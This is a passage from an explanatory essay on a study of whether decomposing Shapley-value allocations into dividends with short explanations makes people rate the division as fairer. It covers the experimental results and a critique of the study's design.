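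### Explaining a division through the axioms

Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, instead kept the Shapley value and tried to make people see it as fair. Their program breaks a game into the dividends from the uniqueness proof, explains in a sentence or two how to divide each one, and shows that the parts add up to the proposed division.

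The researchers first tested the simple parts by asking 120 people whether a division was fair, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In two of these simple games, the Shapley division averaged 5.76 and 5.83, while a division that gave everything to the people who added nothing averaged 2.50 and 2.13.

In the main experiment, 630 people each rated the Shapley division in two of six games. Each person saw the full explanation, the parts without the sentences, a cruder breakdown, a description of each player's largest contribution, a general statement about the Shapley value, or no explanation. The average rating was 5.32 with the full explanation, and the two versions built from the dividends led to higher ratings than the other four in every game. Adding the sentences made no statistically significant difference, which suggests that the higher ratings came mostly from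 seeing the parts.

The high rating for the simple parts seems to conflict with the other experiments, where most people paid the null player something. But the participants who gave that rating judged one proposal, without an equal division or a mixture to compare it with. Someone can agree that it is fair for a colleague who adds nothing to get nothing, and still give that colleague $10 when free to divide the money.

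An explanation can justify a division if it offers reasons that a listener could examine and reject. This one partly does, because each step is visible, and anyone who thinks the third person deserves a share can see exactly where the program gives that person nothing. Its weak point is the step that adds up the parts, which relies on additivity. That step is hardest to follow in games such as the gloves, where one of the parts is negative. With a pair of gloves worth $12, the owner of the scarce glove gets $6 from each of two possible pairs, then loses $4 as a third of a $12 deduction that exists only in the calculation. Ratings under the full explanation were lower in the three games with negative parts, and Nizri and colleagues think the mix of positive and negative parts may have confused people.

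The experiment also didn't test an equally clear explanation of a rival division. A program could break the same game into the same parts, give the third person a small share of each for belonging to the group, and show that the shares still add up, because the egalitarian Shapley values are additive too. If people rated that division just as fair after reading its explanation, the gain in acceptance would come from clear presentation and would give no reason to prefer the Shapley value. A better experiment would show people both explanations and let them choose.
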